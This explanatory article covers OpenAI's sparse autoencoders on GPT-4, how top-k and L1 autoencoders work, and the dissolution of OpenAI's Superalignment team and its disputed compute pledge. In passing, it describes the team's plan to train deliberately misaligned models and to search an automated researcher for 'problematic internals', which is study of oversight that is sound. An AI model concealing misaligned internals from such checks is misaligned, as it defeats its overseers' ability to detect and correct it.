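# OpenAI's Sparse Autoencoders on GPT-4 and the End of the Superalignment Team

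## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why train one on GPT-4?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the numbers that a language model computes while processing text and rewrites them as a few active units from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can recognize, such as a city or a kind of programming mistake. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (June 6, 2024) announced an autoencoder with 16 million units trained on GPT‑4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) gave the technical account in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They had done the work in OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved a few weeks before the paper came out.

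OpenAI explained the purpose of sparse autoencoders by comparing language models with cars. Engineers can assess a car's safety and fix its faults because they know the specifications of its components. With a language model, people design only the training algorithm, and the resulting network isn't divided into parts that anyone can identify. A method that split the network's activity into recognizable parts would give safety researchers something to inspect besides the model's output.

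### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and the numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer activations. In GPT‑2 small, an older OpenAI model that takes little compute to experiment on, the residual stream is 768 numbers long.

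One way to study this is to check which texts activate each neuron, an individual unit inside a layer. This occasionally works, but more often the texts have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the rival AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit monosemantic if it is active for only one recognizable concept.

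The usual explanation is called superposition. A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but a great many more that are nearly at right angles. If a model represents each concept as a direction, and the directions can overlap slightly, it can store far more concepts than it has dimensions. Concepts with overlapping directions interfere with each other when they are present together, but this interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that any given passage involves only a few of them. On this account, a neuron is one axis of the space, and the directions of many unrelated concepts point partly along it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from spring 2024, compared such a network to a compressed version of a much larger one in which every concept has its own neuron.

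Superposition was a hypothesis about real models, based largely on evidence from small artificial ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues produced it in toy networks. They expected it to occur in real networks too, but were much less certain that their results on geometry and learning dynamics would carry over. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents superposition as the way to understand polysemantic neurons. It adds that superposition suits rare features best and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

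Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, but gave up because removing superposition does not ensure that each neuron has a single meaning. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though this model has no superposition.

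### How the autoencoder works

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and look for the concept directions after training. This problem is called dictionary learning, and the goal is to find a large set of directions such that every activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. That requires recovering a long list of numbers from a short one, which is feasible only under the assumption that most of the long list is zero. Even then, solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder, a deliberately weak approximation, because it can handle very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

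The autoencoder has two layers. An encoder takes in the activation vector and computes one number for each of its units, or latents, of which there are many more than the vector has entries. Any number below zero becomes zero, an operation called ReLU. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents that remain. Gao and colleagues took the standard 2023 version as their baseline. Write $x$ for the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ for its reconstruction and $z_i$ for the activity of latent number $i$, out of $n$. The encoder has a weight vector $w_i$ and an offset $c_i$ for each latent, and computes

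$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is a further offset that all the latents share, and taking the maximum with zero is the ReLU step. The decoder has a second vector for each latent, $v_i$, and adds these vectors up in proportion to how active the latents are:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i v_i$$

The vectors $w_i$ and $v_i$ and the offsets are what the autoencoder learns. Training adjusts them to make this loss as small as possible:

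$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all the active latents, so each one increases the loss. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0, but they use L1 instead because a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising it makes fewer latents fire but worsens the reconstruction, so researchers have to find a good value by trial. OpenAI's version replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest latents for each token.

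This loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity. It doesn't measure whether people can understand the resulting latents, which has to be tested separately.

### From latents to features

Each latent has a direction, namely its decoder vector $v_i$: the pattern that it adds to the reconstruction whenever it is on. The direction by itself is a list of numbers and tells a reader nothing. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the latent is active, and read those passages, its activating examples. Then they guess at the common thread. (Anthropic's papers call the units themselves "features". Here a latent is the unit, and a feature is the concept that people think it represents.)

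OpenAI labeled one of the GPT‑4 latents it published as phrases about things, especially humans, being flawed. The latent is active in passages that share hardly any vocabulary: a parent's reassurance that everyone has terrible days, a programmer's remark that every system has warts, and a sermon about churches not being free from human corruption.

Such a label is a conjecture, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues set a standard for testing it. They examined a latent that seemed to represent Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. When they set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. To test whether an autoencoder merely picks up patterns in the text rather than in the model, they also trained one on the model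 with its weights randomly shuffled. Many of the resulting latents only tracked single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

Arabic script is a convenient case because a computer can check it. For a more representative test, one author scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, using passages from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The test had only one rater and 162 units, but the gap is hard to explain by chance.

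Sampling across activation strengths matters because the strongest examples make a latent look more specific than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the company's next paper, objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the time the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Anthropic's researchers had reported that weak activations extend to other bridges and tourist sights, but they argued that large activations have the most effect on what the model does. That defense is reasonable if the aim is to steer a model, but less reassuring if the aim is to detect a particular concept without false alarms.

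### Why the dictionary had to be large

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that an autoencoder for GPT‑4 has to be enormous, because the model can discuss a very wide range of subjects and each concept may need its own latent. OpenAI estimated that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features".

The best evidence came from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest autoencoder. For a few hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they then compared how often the word appeared in the training text with whether the concept had its own latent. A concept had an even chance of having one once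 its frequency reached roughly one over the number of working latents. By that rule, an autoencoder would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Larger dictionaries also make finer distinctions. Anthropic's smallest autoencoder had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. But if broad latents keep splitting into narrow ones, a small dictionary may be a coarse summary rather than an incomplete list, and Bricken and colleagues suggested that such summaries could be useful for big models. A dictionary can also capture a concept without having a separate latent for it. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together pick out New York City. The case for a large dictionary is therefore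 strongest for someone who wants a latent for each rare thing, as a safety researcher looking for rare and dangerous behavior might.

### The field in spring 2024

As of 2023, the method had worked only on small models. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. When they replaced the layer's activations with the output of their main autoencoder, which had 4,096 latents, the model kept 79 percent of the layer's benefit to its predictions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently took the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and thanked five members of OpenAI's interpretability team for discussing the experiments. It was not yet known whether the method would work on a commercial model.

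Anthropic answered that question on May 21, 2024, sixteen days before OpenAI's announcement. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, where they expected to find more abstract concepts. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

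Some of the latents were abstract. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced it to a high value on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. Sonnet gave the output of the correct program when they forced the latent far below zero on faulty code. For 82 percent of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3, so the latents were not just copies of individual neurons.

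The weakness of these autoencoders was that many latents were dead, meaning they had not been active once in 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents rose from 2 percent in the smallest autoencoder to 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, where only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. The largest autoencoder was eight times the size of the middle one but had only roughly four times as many working latents, and researchers who expected to need billions could not continue at that rate. Gao and colleagues cited these figures to explain why they had worked on the problem.

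OpenAI's researchers studied individual neurons before they turned to autoencoders. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT‑4 read examples of text that activated a neuron in GPT‑2 and write a short explanation of the neuron. A model then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the prediction matched the real activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that just over 1,000, about one in 300, reached 0.8. Even a high score could mislead. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a later test of the same data, found that even the most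 confident explanations had high error rates and little causal effect.

OpenAI named polysemantic neurons as one possible reason for the poor scores. Better explanations could not have fixed that problem, so researchers needed to study something other than individual neurons. Leo Gao, later the lead author of the GPT‑4 paper, had already run the project's experiments on finding directions to explain instead of neurons. On March 12, 2024, OpenAI's researchers released the tool that *Transformer Debugger* (2024) introduced, which used autoencoder latents as well as neurons. The tool helps a researcher investigate why a small model chose one token over another. It identifies the neurons, attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) and latents that contributed to the choice, and shows an automatically written explanation for each. The researcher can then intervene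 on them and see how the model's behavior changes.

Six of the GPT‑4 paper's nine authors had worked on the neuron explanations, and five had worked on the debugger. Gao, Henk Tillman, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Leike worked on all three projects.

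## What was the Superalignment team promised, and how did it end?

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, eleven months before it published the GPT‑4 autoencoder. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and could even cause human extinction. They admitted that they had no way to control such a system. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, by mid-2027, and would count the problem as solved only if their evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

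### The plan and the pledge

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once models became too capable for people to judge their work. They therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at the job as a human, and run it on vast amounts of computing power to help align smarter systems.

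Such a researcher might itself be misaligned, so the team planned to check it by automating the search for bad behavior and for "problematic internals". OpenAI called the second search automated interpretability, and GPT‑4's neuron explanations from earlier that year were an early attempt at it. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. Other researchers would work on the training itself, using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems and studying how models extend human supervision to tasks that people can't supervise. Interpretability was one of several lines of work, and the announcement did not mention sparse autoencoders.

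The team's other main output, from its work on supervision, was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). The researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves.

OpenAI stated its compute pledge twice in the announcement, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it said that a fifth of the compute it had secured so far would go, over four years, toward "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

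A reader of the opening paragraph could easily conclude that the team would get the compute, but the later passage assigns it to a problem that several teams would work on. Leike used both versions in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month. He said that the compute was for "this effort", then rephrased that as the effort of aligning superintelligence. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted him as saying that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount" and that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one.

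In both versions, the 20 percent is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later doubled its compute, the promised amount would be a tenth of the new total. The words "to date" rule out the much larger commitment reported by the South China Morning Post, a fifth of whatever OpenAI secured over the following four years. OpenAI did not say how much compute it had, how it would count the 20 percent or how much it would provide each year.

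### From the board crisis to the dissolution

The team effectively lost Sutskever, one of its leaders, after less than five months. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman and gave him the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly regretted his part, and Altman returned. Sutskever and several other members who had helped fire Altman then left the board. Goldman and Kahn (2024) wrote in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that board members and some employees had disagreed about the safety of OpenAI's technology.

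Sutskever did not formally leave the company until May 2024. The most detailed account of the team's last months is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune magazine article. It cites unnamed people familiar with the team who said that Sutskever never came back to work, and that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's research and no part in directing it. Some other reports said he led the team remotely until he left. If Kahn's sources are right, Leike ran the team alone for nearly six months, a period that included the release of the Transformer Debugger.

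Other safety researchers left in early 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022, quit in April and told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. By May 21, Kahn had counted at least six recent departures besides those of Sutskever and Leike. They came from several teams, so the count does not show how many people left Superalignment.

Sutskever's departure became public on Tuesday, May 14. *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the research director, would replace him as chief scientist. Sutskever made no complaint in his farewell message, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as a person in all areas) that was safe and beneficial. Leike resigned within hours, according to *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024).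 His entire public message on May 15 was "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Kahn's article dates the resignation to Friday, May 17, but that was the day Leike explained why he had resigned.

Bloomberg reported the dissolution that same Friday. OpenAI said it would no longer keep Superalignment as a separate team and was integrating its members more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) added that, according to the company, this change had begun "weeks ago", which would mean OpenAI was already breaking up the team before its leaders resigned.

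Kahn's unnamed sources said instead that after Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have started moving people in April and told the rest in May. It is unclear whether Leike left partly because of the reorganization or whether OpenAI completed it because he left.

### Leike's statement and the leadership's reply

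In his posts on May 17, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security, monitoring, robustness against attacks, alignment and effects on society among the areas it neglected. In the best-known line, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had presented a new model, GPT‑4o, earlier that week.

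Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made the research harder and harder. Because he had run the team and posted under his own name, his posts are the best evidence that it was short of resources. He did not give an amount, though, or accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20 percent pledge.

Altman agreed with Leike the same day that the company had "a lot more to do". On Saturday, May 18, Brockman posted a longer reply, signed for both of them. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted their assurance that they would accept later release dates if a model had not yet met their safety standard. Windows Central quoted their statement that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI. They wrote that what they learned from real systems would help guide them, and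 called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop.

Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. That was close to the disagreement Leike had described, since OpenAI had created Superalignment to work on systems that did not yet exist. The reply did not address Leike's complaint about compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the reply lengthy but vague.

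The Decoder also discussed the possibility that the team fell because OpenAI's managers had concluded that the danger was exaggerated and therefore cut its resources. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, made a harsher version of this argument. He wrote that people who convince one another of an impending evil grow more extreme until the organization that pays them pushes them aside. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's role. He thought AGI was possible within two or three years and that companies might have to slow down training and deployment if it came early. His appointment counts against the idea that OpenAI no longer took AGI seriously, but its leaders could share his view and still prefer to spend the compute on products.

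### Where the researchers went

OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its general research organization. Malay Mail (2024), citing American media, reported that some members had left the company instead. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered their safety and responsibility teams. All three companies argued that safety work benefits from being done throughout an organization. Critics replied that only a dedicated team ensures that the work gets resources and influence over decisions. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the company's side but thought the critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

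For interpretability, the company's argument has some merit, because researchers who study a frontier model need access to it and to the people who build it. The critics' argument depends on a separate team having someone powerful enough to defend it. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough political capital to secure its compute. By their account, then, Superalignment had remained a separate team in name since November but had lost much of the benefit of being one.

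In late May OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee under Altman to make recommendations on safety and security decisions across its projects. Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as Superalignment, which is misleading because Superalignment had been a research group. The team's research, including the autoencoder project, continued in the departments that took in its members. Sutskever and Leike both co-authored the GPT‑4 paper, which came out on June 6.

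More people left over the summer. By August 26, Fortune (2024) counted Schulman among the safety researchers who had gone, along with Steven Bills, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Yuri Burda, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov and Jonathan Uesato. Schulman had held Leike's old role for little more than three months at most. Bills was the first author of the neuron explanations, Burns was the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, and Wu co-wrote the GPT‑4 autoencoder paper. Kokotajlo, a former employee who had quit in protest, estimated to the magazine that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left. Whatever the exact share, the named departures show that the losses went well beyond the team's two leaders.

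### Did the team get its compute?

On May 21, four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the Superalignment team anything close to the computing power it had promised, which was 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him this, all anonymously.

The sources also said that OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter and that the team's regular share was far below a fifth. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but the company's leaders routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said that the shortage delayed the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI,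 McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Kahn's six sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after the board crisis, which fits Leike's phrase "over the past few months". If they are right, the team suffered because Sutskever had turned against Altman and lost. The sixth said that the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean that OpenAI was already failing to provide it when Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leading the team.

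Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their equity, their jobs or both. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that he was embarrassed by it. Anonymity weakens the evidence, because readers can't tell which sources had seen the allocation figures and which had heard about them from colleagues. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike had already complained under his own name about a lack of compute.

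According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This agrees with Kahn's account, though the two publications may have relied on some of the same people.

That summer, five United States senators wrote to Altman. In the letter, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), they first asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". The original pledge was narrower and concerned the alignment of superintelligence. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI would uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Kwon also wrote that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety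 work in general, not just one team. On August 1, Altman described the pledge as "at least 20%" for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduced.

### What the pledge could have meant

Kwon and Altman disputed what OpenAI had promised, but not how little compute the team had received. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company would count the 20 percent, and gave three possible schedules: 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table lists these schedules alongside the two readings of the pledge as a commitment to more than one team.

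| Reading of the pledge | What the team would have received | How it fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year, for the team | A fifth of the July 2023 compute from the start | All of Kahn's sources contradict it |
| 20 percent in total, spread evenly, for the team | 5 percent a year | The figure of 1 to 2 percent is too low for it |
| 20 percent in total, mostly in the last year, for the team | 1 to 2 percent a year at first, then 14 to 17 percent | The low early share fits, but OpenAI dissolved the team in the first year |
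| 20 percent for superintelligence alignment, in any team | No guaranteed share | It fits the 2023 wording, but the team's budget alone can't test it |
| 20 percent for all safety work at the company | No guaranteed share | Kwon and Altman described it this way in 2024, but the 2023 wording is narrower |

The case against an even 5 percent a year depends on the figure from 2026, because Kahn's sources said only that the team got nowhere near 20 percent, which would also be true if it got 5 percent. The figure from 2026 may refer to a larger total than OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute had doubled by then, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would equal 2 to 4 percent of the old one, still less than 5 percent.

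A schedule that left most of the compute for the last year is harder to rule out. It would have made some sense, since the team had to develop its methods before it could carry out its plan to run an automated researcher at scale. But the team would have known about such a schedule, and Kahn's source said that nobody ever explained one. The refusals of extra compute give no sign of such a plan, though they don't disprove it.

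The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's later position on who was meant to get the compute. OpenAI said then that many teams would contribute, and Leike's own description in the podcast allowed for that, so it is too simple to say that the company explicitly promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its compute. But the announcement does not support extending the promise to all safety work. OpenAI promised the 20 percent for superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias.

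Under the 2024 version, safety work on ChatGPT would count toward the 20 percent, so OpenAI could have kept its promise even while turning down the Superalignment team's requests.

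## How does the top-k autoencoder work?

The autoencoders that the Superalignment team's interpretability researchers trained on GPT‑4 differ from the standard 2023 kind mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. A top-k autoencoder keeps the *k* largest latents for each token, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the activations from what is left, whereas the standard kind penalizes activity. Gabriel Goh suggested the rule, according to the contributions list in Gao and colleagues' paper. Makhzani and Frey had introduced it about ten years earlier at the University of Toronto, in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and tested it on small images.

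### One training step

GPT‑4 reads a passage of 64 tokens, and the researchers record the residual stream at one layer. They normalize each activation vector by subtracting the average of its entries from every entry, then scaling the vector to length 1. Without the scaling, a few very long vectors would dominate the error. At most layers of GPT‑2 small, for example, the vector for the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as the others.

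Call the normalized vector $x$. The autoencoder subtracts its offset $b$, which starts out as a central point in a sample of activation vectors and changes during training. The encoder then compares the result with each latent's encoder vector $w_i$:

$$p_i = w_i \cdot (x - b)$$

The number $p_i$ is the latent's pre-activation. It is high when the input points strongly in the direction of $w_i$. The top-k rule turns pre-activations into latent values:

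$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The decoder is the same as in the standard version, and the loss is now just the squared error:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i v_i \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $b$ and the vectors of the selected latents to reduce this error. A latent outside the top *k* adds nothing to the reconstruction, so training on that token doesn't adjust it.

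Suppose an autoencoder has six latents and *k* = 2, and the pre-activations for some token are 3.1, 0.4, 2.2, 0.9, −1.0 and 1.7. The top-k rule keeps the two largest, 3.1 and 2.2, and sets the rest to 0, so the reconstruction is $b + 3.1v_1 + 2.2v_3$. A ReLU would have removed only the −1.0 and left five latents active. The top-k rule acts as a threshold that changes from token to token. For this token, any threshold between 1.7 and 2.2 gives the same result.

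Gao and colleagues found that a few details made little difference. The standard encoder adds a separate offset to each latent. Leaving it out made training slightly longer but didn't change the final error. Their code also applies a ReLU to rule out negative latents, but the *k* largest pre-activations are almost always positive. After each training step, they rescale every decoder vector to length 1. An L1 autoencoder needs this (or an adjusted penalty), because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder vectors. In a top-k autoencoder the rescaling is optional, but it reduced the error slightly.

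### Where the rule comes from

Choosing the *k* latents with the largest pre-activations is a shortcut. Finding the *k* directions that together rebuild the vector best would require checking far too many combinations. The shortcut can pick the wrong latents because the directions in a large dictionary overlap, so a latent can have a high pre-activation only because its direction resembles that of another latent that belongs in the sum.

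Makhzani and Frey worked out a condition under which the shortcut is safe. They assumed that the input is exactly a sum of *k* directions of length 1, with weights that run from $z_1$, the largest, down to $z_k$, the smallest, and that each encoder vector is the same as its decoder vector. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, measured by their dot product without its sign. Overlaps can push the pre-activation of a correct latent down to $z_k - k\mu z_1$ at worst, and that of a wrong latent up to $k\mu z_1$ at worst. The top *k* are therefore the right ones whenever

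$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

With two latents at 3.1 and 2.2, the condition holds as long as no overlap exceeds about 0.18.

This guarantee is too weak for language models. In the 768 dimensions of GPT‑2 small, a dictionary of many thousands of directions must contain at least one pair that overlaps by about 0.036. Even if all the active latents were equally strong, the condition would fail for any *k* above 13, and OpenAI mostly used 32 or more. The rule can still pick latents well in practice, because the condition covers the worst case and overlaps with opposite signs partly cancel, but only experiments can justify using it on GPT‑4.

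In small experiments, Makhzani and Frey trained autoencoders with 1,000 latents on images of handwritten digits, then fitted a simple classifier to the latents. With *k* = 25, the classifier got 1.35 percent of the test images wrong, compared with 1.60 percent for the best of the other methods they tried. The latents represented short pieces of pen stroke at *k* = 100 and something closer to whole digits at *k* = 10, where the error rate rose to 2.10 percent. A very small *k* thus gives few active latents to inspect, but each may combine parts that a reader would want to see separately.

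### How an L1 penalty shrinks values

The top-k rule leaves the values of the latents it keeps alone, whereas an L1 penalty makes them too small. The effect is easiest to see if the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, since each latent then has its own separate share of the loss. If the input contains 3.1 units of a latent's direction and the penalty weight λ is 0.6, that share is

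$$(3.1 - z)^2 + 0.6z$$

At *z* = 3.1 the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is 1.86. Lowering *z* slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error. The loss is lowest where its derivative, $-2(3.1 - z) + 0.6$, equals zero, which is at *z* = 2.8. The squared error there is 0.09 and the penalty is 1.68, for a total of 1.77. Training therefore settles on a value that is 0.3 too low, because its loss is lower than that of the correct value.

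The penalty reduces every active latent by λ/2, where λ is the penalty weight, regardless of the latent's size. In an example from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024), a latent with a true value of 1 shrinks to 1/2 when λ is 1.

When λ is 0.6 in the six-latent example, the five positive values fall to 2.8, 0.1, 1.9, 0.6 and 1.4. All five latents stay active, so the result isn't sparse. Keeping only two active requires raising λ to 3.4, which lowers their values by 1.7, from 3.1 and 2.2 to 1.4 and 0.5. The squared error is 10.64. The top-k rule selects the same two latents with a squared error of 4.86, all of it from the latents it leaves out.

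In a real dictionary the directions overlap, so the shrinkage isn't uniform and researchers have to measure it. To do this, Gao and colleagues ran the encoders of trained autoencoders, then froze the decoder and the selection of active latents. Next they searched for the positive values of those latents that minimized reconstruction error. If the L1 penalty had shrunk the latents, the search should raise them, and in ReLU autoencoders it did so on average. In top-k autoencoders the changes were smaller and had no bias in either direction.

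Refining the values improved the reconstructions of both kinds of autoencoder, and the language model's predictions when it ran on those reconstructions. But it closed only part of the gap between the two kinds, so shrinkage can't be the only reason top-k does better. The rest must come from which latents the encoder selects and which directions the decoder has learned, since the experiment held these fixed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had similarly found that scaling the latents back up after training did not fully repair an L1 autoencoder, because the penalty can also lead training to worse directions.

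*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates the selection problem with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes above zero, when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the latent's offset removes them but reduces the correct values by the same amount. A threshold above zero removes the false positives without changing the high values, and the top-k rule has much the same effect.

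### Dead latents and the two remedies

Under the top-k rule, the main loss doesn't correct a latent that is never among the *k* largest, so that latent may stay inactive for good. Makhzani and Frey had already run into this problem with 1,000 latents. Early in training, a few latents each became tied to a group of images, and training kept strengthening them while the others stayed as they were. They solved this by starting with *k* = 100, so that nearly every latent got some training, and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of the run.

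Only a tiny share of latents can be active at once in a dictionary of the size OpenAI wanted. With 2 million latents and *k* = 32, the average latent is active on about one token in 62,500. OpenAI, like Anthropic, counted a latent as dead once it had been inactive for 10 million tokens, during which an average latent would have been active 160 times. Latents also die in autoencoders that don't use top-k. Anthropic's largest autoencoder used an L1 penalty, and about two-thirds of its latents were dead. Dead latents take up memory and computing time, and the reconstruction is worse than it would be if they were active.

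Gao and colleagues used two remedies. The simpler one was to initialize each latent with a random decoder direction and point its encoder vector the same way, which makes the encoder's weight matrix the transpose of the decoder's, up to scale. If the two vectors were unrelated, a token that matched the encoder vector $w_i$ would activate the latent, and the decoder would then add a vector $v_i$ that had nothing to do with the token. That would usually increase the error, so training would push the latent's pre-activation down, perhaps until it dropped out of the top *k* permanently. When the vectors share a direction, the latent adds back roughly the part of the input that it responded to, so it can be useful from the first step.

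The vectors are tied in this way only at the start, and training can then move them apart. Makhzani and Frey had kept them identical throughout. Researchers at Anthropic described the same starting rule at about the same time as OpenAI. In a test on GPT‑2 small with 131,072 latents, the rule substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

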